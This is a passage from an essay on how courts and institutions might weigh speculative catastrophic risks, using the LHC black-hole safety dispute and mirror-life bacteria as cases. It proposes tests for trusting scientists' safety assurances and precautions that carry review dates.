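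Johnson counts all five members of the group as CERN theorists, although a revised version of the report lists one of them at an institute in Moscow. One member, Mangano, had co-written the paper the group relied on. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that another member, John Ellis, later said such reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion". He meant that the cosmic ray argument answered every new fear. He may have been right, but a reviewer who thinks the answer is obvious is a poor choice to look for mistakes in it.

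### Why the lawsuits failed

Opponents sued in several places, and by late 2009 no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe:

- A Swiss court dismissed a case because a treaty protects CERN from lawsuits in Switzerland.
- German plaintiffs tried to make their government use its membership of CERN to prevent the collider from running at full power. They lost, and in early 2009 they were appealing to the Federal Constitutional Court.
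- The European Court of Human Rights refused a request for emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons.
- In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho argued that the United States had to publish an environmental impact statement because it had helped to pay for the collider. Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that the American contribution was too small a connection to give her court jurisdiction.

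Gillmor did not ridicule the plaintiffs. She wrote that the debate concerned more people than physicists, and suggested that it belonged in politics.

### How a court could weigh science it cannot follow

Johnson thinks courts should be prepared to decide such cases, and shows why their usual methods fail. American plaintiffs can sometimes get a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an activity until a trial is over, by showing that they raise "serious questions" and that they would suffer far more without the order than the defendant would with it. Because the loss of the Earth outweighs any delay to an experiment, the decision depends on whether the questions are serious, and a judge cannot settle that by checking the physics.

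Putting a price on the harm does not help. At $5 million a life, the deaths of six billion people would be a loss of $30 quadrillion. Counting everyone who might live during the next five billion years, at $129,000 for each year of life, Johnson gets:

129,000 × (6 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁹) = 3.87 × 10²⁴ dollars

But American courts generally award damages for harms such as the suffering before a death and the losses of surviving relatives, not for the death itself, so the damages might be zero if everyone died instantly.

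Johnson proposes that judges examine what they can understand, namely the people involved and the kind of argument they make. He suggests four questions:

- Is the underlying theory new, or changing quickly?
- How likely are errors in the data, assumptions or calculations?
- Could honest scientists have overlooked a danger because of loyalty to their group or years of commitment to the project?
- Who stands to gain from a finding of safety?

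A court can order people to hand over documents and testify under oath, so it could learn things about the last two questions that no outside critic could.

There is some evidence that these questions matter. In 2003 the physicist Adrian Kent found that two teams had misinterpreted their own figures in safety papers on the earlier collider at Brookhaven. Under certain assumptions, one team had put the chance of catastrophe at no more than one in 5,000 and called that limit comfortable. After Kent's criticism, the team revised the limit to one in 50,000 and stopped saying what level of risk was acceptable. According to Johnson, three of the team's four members were planning experiments at the collider.

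In his later paper, Johnson adds that judges should compare what scientists say about safety with what they say elsewhere. Don Lincoln, a particle physicist, wrote both that nobody knows how gravity works at the smallest scales and that the collider posed "precisely zero risk". The two statements are compatible, since observations of dense stars could show that a danger is absent even if the theory is incomplete. But such evidence cannot establish that the risk is "precisely zero".

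The main problem with Johnson's method is that it tests how far to trust an assurance, not how dangerous the experiment is. Most frontier research involves new theory and specialists whose careers depend on the work, so a strict judge could stop nearly all of it. Johnson is aware of this danger and doesn't say whether the collider should have stopped. His four questions are a better reason to order an independent review than to ban an experiment.

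A judge should also put the same questions to the critics. Otto Rössler, a German scientist known for his work on chaos theory, calculated that the Earth might end a little over five years after the first full-energy collisions. Two journals rejected his work, and a gravity specialist whom CERN asked to comment found it inconsistent.

### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things use right-handed DNA and build their proteins from left-handed amino acids. Chemists can make many of the opposite forms, but no one has made a living organism from them.

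In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror organisms could endanger other life. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* also describes this warning. Mirror bacteria are the main fear. Immune systems, predators and most medicines work on molecules of the usual handedness, so mirror bacteria might escape them all, spread and do irreversible harm, according to RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026).

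The threat depends on at least three premises: that someone can build a mirror bacterium, that it could thrive outside a laboratory, and that natural defences would not contain it. Cara (2026) asked a range of scientists about them for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, said that building one would require a complete set of mirror enzymes, genes and membranes that worked together, and that nobody knows whether the result could compete with ordinary life. One respondent did not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody had come close to making mirror life, while another was terrified of what would happen if it escaped.

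The reply that nobody has come close is about when the danger might arrive, not whether it is real. It is a good reason not to panic, but it supports doing nothing only if people will have enough warning and time to act once someone does come close.

John Glass, a synthetic biologist, told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror organisms is a very bad idea, as Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. Ireland adds that preventing their creation is harder than it sounds. Mirror molecules may lead to better medicines, and some scientists argue that the research can continue safely. A rule therefore has to separate useful chemistry from steps towards an organism, and people disagree about where to draw that line.

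By the summer of 2026, scientists had held conferences on mirror life, including one in Paris, and the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board had taken it up. Some scientists wanted a ban on any research that could lead to it. In RAND's report, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues advise American policymakers to start work on laws and treaties alongside quicker measures, because laws and treaties take so long, and to treat countermeasures as a limited fallback. Another RAND paper, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (2026), by Parker, Crawford and colleagues, calls mirror life hypothetical and attributes the warning to "some scientists". This wording lets readers take the danger seriously without thinking anyone has shown it to be real.

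Mirror life deserves attention more than most disputed threats do, because biologists can describe how it would cause harm. They also know independently that enzymes and immune receptors often distinguish left-handed from right-handed molecules, and they can test parts of the argument with mirror molecules that cannot reproduce.

### Who has an interest in the answer?

Johnson thinks it would be a scandal if a drug company relied on five of its own employees to declare a new medicine safe. Independent reviewers were hard to find in particle physics, however. CERN boasted that half of all particle physicists came there for their research, so the people best able to check the safety argument were mostly CERN's users or their friends.

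People who want to prevent a restriction can also have an interest in how others judge the evidence. The tobacco company Philip Morris, for example, funded The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, a supposedly independent body that demanded full proof before any action on passive smoking. There was already good evidence that passive smoking was harmful. Demanding full proof can sound like ordinary scientific caution, but it allowed the company to treat each remaining doubt as a reason to do nothing.

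CERN's conflict of interest was mostly in the open, while Philip Morris hid its role, so outsiders could discount CERN's assurances more easily. Neither conflict shows that an argument is false. Critics have interests too, since campaigners may gain donations or attention from a frightening claim. Ellis suggested that Wagner was suing for money, but Johnson points out that Wagner had asked for an injunction, not damages.

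It helps to have different people raise a threat, estimate it and decide what risk is acceptable. Insiders are often the first to notice a danger, as Berg's group did, and estimating it well requires their expertise. But they have no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. The physicist Francesco Calogero suggested appointing one team to assess an experiment as objectively as possible and another to try to prove it dangerous. Kent wanted institutions to agree on an acceptable level of risk well before an experiment, and to have people with no stake in the experiment check whether it met that standard.

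These reforms would have suited the collider. Astronomers from outside particle physics could have checked the white dwarf data, and a public body could have set the limit before anyone knew whether the machine would meet it.

### Measures that end

Until the judges reach a conclusion, the response should depend on how good the evidence is and how hard the measure would be to undo. With mirror life as the example, it could look like this:

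| Response | When it is justified | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Someone can say how the harm would happen | Test how immune cells react to mirror molecules | Results that settle the question, or no test left worth running |
| Monitor | Early studies leave the danger open | Track progress towards a mirror cell that can copy itself | Good evidence that such a cell could not survive in nature |
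| Take cheap, reversible steps | Evidence supports part of the mechanism | Funders stop paying for attempts to build whole mirror organisms | The same evidence, or proof that natural defences work |
| Restrict | Evidence supports most of the mechanism, and milder steps would act too late | A law against making mirror organisms | Strong evidence, checked by outsiders, that natural defences work |

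Each measure needs a review date and a finding, stated in advance, that would end it. LessWrong's ban on discussing the basilisk had neither. Having to name that finding also shows whether the measure's supporters can imagine any evidence that would change their minds.

A pause is useful mainly because people can learn something during it. Suppose that p is the probability that a threat is real, q is the chance that investigators would discover this during the pause and then prevent the harm, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of waiting. The pause is worthwhile if:

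p × q × H > C

If p is 1 percent and q is 50 percent, a pause is justified only if the threatened harm is more than 200 times as large as the loss from waiting. A seven-month delay to a few types of experiment could easily meet that condition. But if nobody knows how to investigate the threat, q is close to zero and the pause achieves almost nothing. In that case, its supporters are in effect asking for a permanent ban and should defend it as one.

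If a precaution continues automatically after its review date, its opponents have to make the case for ending it, and they may wait decades. A sensible default is therefore for most precautions to lapse unless their supporters make the case for renewal. If the feared harm is irreversible and the evidence for it is fairly good, the measure can stay in force, provided that reviewers must publish a reasoned decision by the deadline.

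### When a review would come too late

Critics may object that a review cannot help once an irreversible disaster has begun. In August 2008 Ellis told colleagues that the best way to end the argument about the collider was to get it working, and that within weeks everyone would know the safety group was right. Johnson points out that a few weeks of operation could not have shown this. By Giddings and Mangano's own worst-case calculation, a stable black hole might need at least 300,000 years to destroy the Earth, so a first month without visible harm would have been expected even if the collider had produced one.

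This is a good objection to fixed dates, so the review should come before the step that nobody can undo, whenever that is. For mirror life, reviewers could meet before anyone tries to assemble a cell that copies itself. For the collider, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga proposed raising the energy gradually. CERN eventually went from 7 to 8 and then 13 trillion electronvolts, but only because an accident had damaged the machine. Gradual steps add safety only if each one can reveal a problem before the next.

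Researchers may also pass a milestone in secret or sooner than expected, so Kalra and colleagues want work on treaties to begin early. Governments can't negotiate a treaty in the week after a laboratory announces a mirror cell, and they can abandon a draft if the danger turns out to be imaginary. But irreversibility doesn't justify every precaution, because the death of a patient whose medicine was delayed by a ban is also irreversible.

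### When there are too many alarms

Another objection is that every alarm takes time and attention from other dangers. Mangano made a similar complaint when the philosopher Toby Ord argued at a 2008 conference that the collider's safety case might contain a mistake. Mangano replied that he could apply Ord's one in 1,000 chance of error "to everything", according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord answered that his reasoning applied only to experiments that could end humanity. When the reporter asked him for another example, he could not think of one. If such experiments are that rare, reviewing each of them carefully would take little attention from other dangers.

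There are many more warnings than experiments, so the first check has to be brief. If 100 warnings arrive in a year and two people spend a week on each, the checks take 200 person-weeks, or about a year's work for four full-time staff. The staff could ask whoever raises a threat to describe how the harm would happen and what finding would show that it won't. They would close most cases at this stage. They should publish their reasons for closing a case and reopen it only when someone brings new evidence.
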